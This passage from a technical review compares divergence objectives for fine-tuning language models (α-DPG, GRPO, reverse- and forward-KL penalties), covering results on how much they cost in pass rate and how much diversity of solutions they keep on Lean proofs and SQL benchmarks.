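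Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by success rate into easy (at least 80%), medium, hard (under 20%) and unsolved. Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made most medium problems easy, but many hard problems became unsolved. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, but only three became unsolved.

The differences in coverage at the top of the range are small. Each test problem is worth half a point, so the best α-DPG model (α = 0.25) solved 177 problems and the base model solved 173. If α = 0.25 failed on three problems that the base model solved, it solved seven that the base model missed, and a split of seven to three could easily be luck. Results for neighbouring settings also suggest how much noise there is, since α = 0.96 solved nine more problems than α = 0.97. The gap of 15 problems between α = 0.25 and GRPO is harder to attribute to chance.

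The result for GRPO with a strong KL penalty fits poorly with the claim that reverse KL is to blame. The penalty is a reverse KL, yet that run solved only three fewer problems than the α = 0.25 run, with a similar pass@1.

It is also unclear how much of the coverage comes from the divergence and how much from stopping far from the target. Every sample from the target passes, but the α = 0.25 policy still failed 38% of its attempts. A GRPO run stopped when its pass@1 reached 62% would be a useful control. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a related test, raising α gradually during training. If the resulting model kept more diversity than one trained at high α from the start, diversity would depend on the path of training as well as the optimum.

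All of this evidence comes from one task and one base model, as they acknowledge. The proofs were also short, and the variance of on-policy weights can grow quickly with length, so low α may behave worse on the much longer responses of current reasoning models.

### Failures or lost solutions

Kruszewski and colleagues derive a formula for what α trades off. Let A be the policy's pass rate and π′ the distribution of its accepted texts. Then

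D_α(π_θ, p) = (1 − A^α) / (α(1 − α)) + A^α · D_α(π′, p)

The first term penalizes failures, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among the successes. At α = 0, the formula becomes −log A + KL(p‖π′), the split that Kim and colleagues used for rejection sampling. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite, so the pass rate dominates the sum.

Two policies from the four-sequence example show where the preference reverses. One fails 30% of the time but keeps AB, BA and BB in the right proportions. The other never fails but outputs AB 98% of the time.

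| α | Fails 30%, right proportions | Never fails, nearly collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 300 | 0.42 |

Which policy is better depends on whether the filter is available when the model is used. Lean can check every proof, so a failed attempt only wastes computation, but filtering can't recover a proof that the model no longer produces. For a chatbot with no checker, a 30% failure rate could be much worse than a lack of variety. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence would be more worrying if the aim were to make a model follow rules about its behaviour.

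Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean paper, argues that the standard reward objective cannot reach the filter target by shrinking β. Because the reverse KL to the filter target is infinite, training has to aim at a reward target with some small β instead, and a small β distorts the comparison between imperfect policies. The objective is

pass rate − β · KL(π_θ‖a)

and when β is small, almost any gain in pass rate justifies a large move away from the base model. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs. One policy is 93% valid and very close to the filter target (a total variation distance of 0.07). Another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output (a distance of 0.54). From Dymetman's figures, the objective prefers the second once β falls below about 0.064.

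A policy that could match the target exactly would beat both, so Dymetman's argument depends on the policy being too limited to do so. A small experiment illustrates this. It has 27 possible three-token sequences, and the filter accepts the nine whose first and last tokens are the same. The base model passes 35% of the time. The policy's choice of third token can depend only on the second, not the first. Trained with a very small β, the policy almost always passed but put 99.6% of its probability on one sequence, with a forward KL of 6.3 from the target.

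The best forward-KL policy of the same kind had a forward KL of 1.02, but it passed only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. Failures account for 0.94 of that KL (−log 0.39), so the texts that pass have nearly the right proportions. The policy is therefore excellent if a filter can remove the failures, at an average of 2.6 draws per accepted text, but hardly worth training otherwise.

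When Dymetman gave the policy enough flexibility to match the target, a small β still led to collapse, because early training pushed the policy toward validity and concentrated it on a single sequence before it could spread out. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β helped a good deal. Flexibility therefore does not always prevent collapse, although the reverse-KL policy in Go and colleagues' experiment did recover.

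Dymetman also proposes choosing β by the pass rate it implies. To target a pass rate μ, set

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z)/Z)

For the target to pass 90% of the time, β should be 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Using one β for many prompts is therefore a problem, because at β = 0.23 the target for a prompt with Z_c = 0.001 passes only 7.5% of the time.

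Other researchers attribute mode collapse to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that with weak regularization and equal rewards, both directions of KL tend to specify concentrated targets. The filter target keeps the base model's proportions, so a solution that dominates in the base model also dominates in the target. The published version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026), rescales the rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability, and reports that this works with either direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, and divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which gives the DPG weight with the reward as the unnormalized target.

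These proposals have a different goal from that of Kruszewski and colleagues, who want to preserve the base model's preferences among correct answers. A mathematician looking for an unusual proof might prefer a flatter target, but someone who wants natural text that passes a filter would not.

### Forward KL as a penalty

Some recent work uses "forward KL" for a penalty added to ordinary reinforcement learning:

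average reward − β · KL(a‖π_θ)

This penalty measures the distance from the base model to the policy, whereas DPG minimizes the distance from the target to the policy. Because the base model also produces wrong answers, the penalty grows to infinity as the policy's probability of producing them falls to zero. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best policy under this penalty always keeps some probability on failures. In the four-sequence example with β = 0.1, the best policy passes 91% of the time, compared with 99.96% under the usual reverse-KL penalty with the same β.

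The penalty also doesn't guarantee diversity when rewards differ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that if one strategy's average reward exceeds every other's by at least Δ, the others together get at most β/Δ of the probability, however common they were in the base model. With β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.2, this limit is 5%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply the penalty only to problems the base model already solves reliably. For a Llama model, they took the training problems it solved in at least six of eight attempts, sampled one more answer to each, and kept only the problems where this answer was correct. The policy learns to reproduce these answers, and trains on the other problems by reinforcement learning without a penalty. Because only correct answers are kept, the penalty is in effect forward KL to the filter target, so on the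 easy problems the method resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on one dataset, Bird, and also tested it on another, Spider.

| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
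| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon penalty | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The direction of the KL penalty made almost no difference on the training dataset. It mattered on Spider, and more so when Li and colleagues tested the same models on mathematics, where the average pass@k was 61.0% with forward KL, 48.5% with reverse KL and 60.4% for the base model. The benefit seems to be less forgetting of other skills, rather than covering more solutions to the training task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because a standard reverse-KL penalty applies to every problem, including those the model can't yet solve.

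*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), by contrast, found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than forward KL for mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This was probably because forward KL kept the model's output too random.

Li and colleagues also varied how many problems the Jensen–Shannon penalty covered. When they applied both the penalty and reinforcement learning to every problem, the model reached a pass@16 of 76.6% on Bird. This was the only setting in that comparison to beat the base model. The model's single answers were correct 57.4% of the time, less often than with GRPO.
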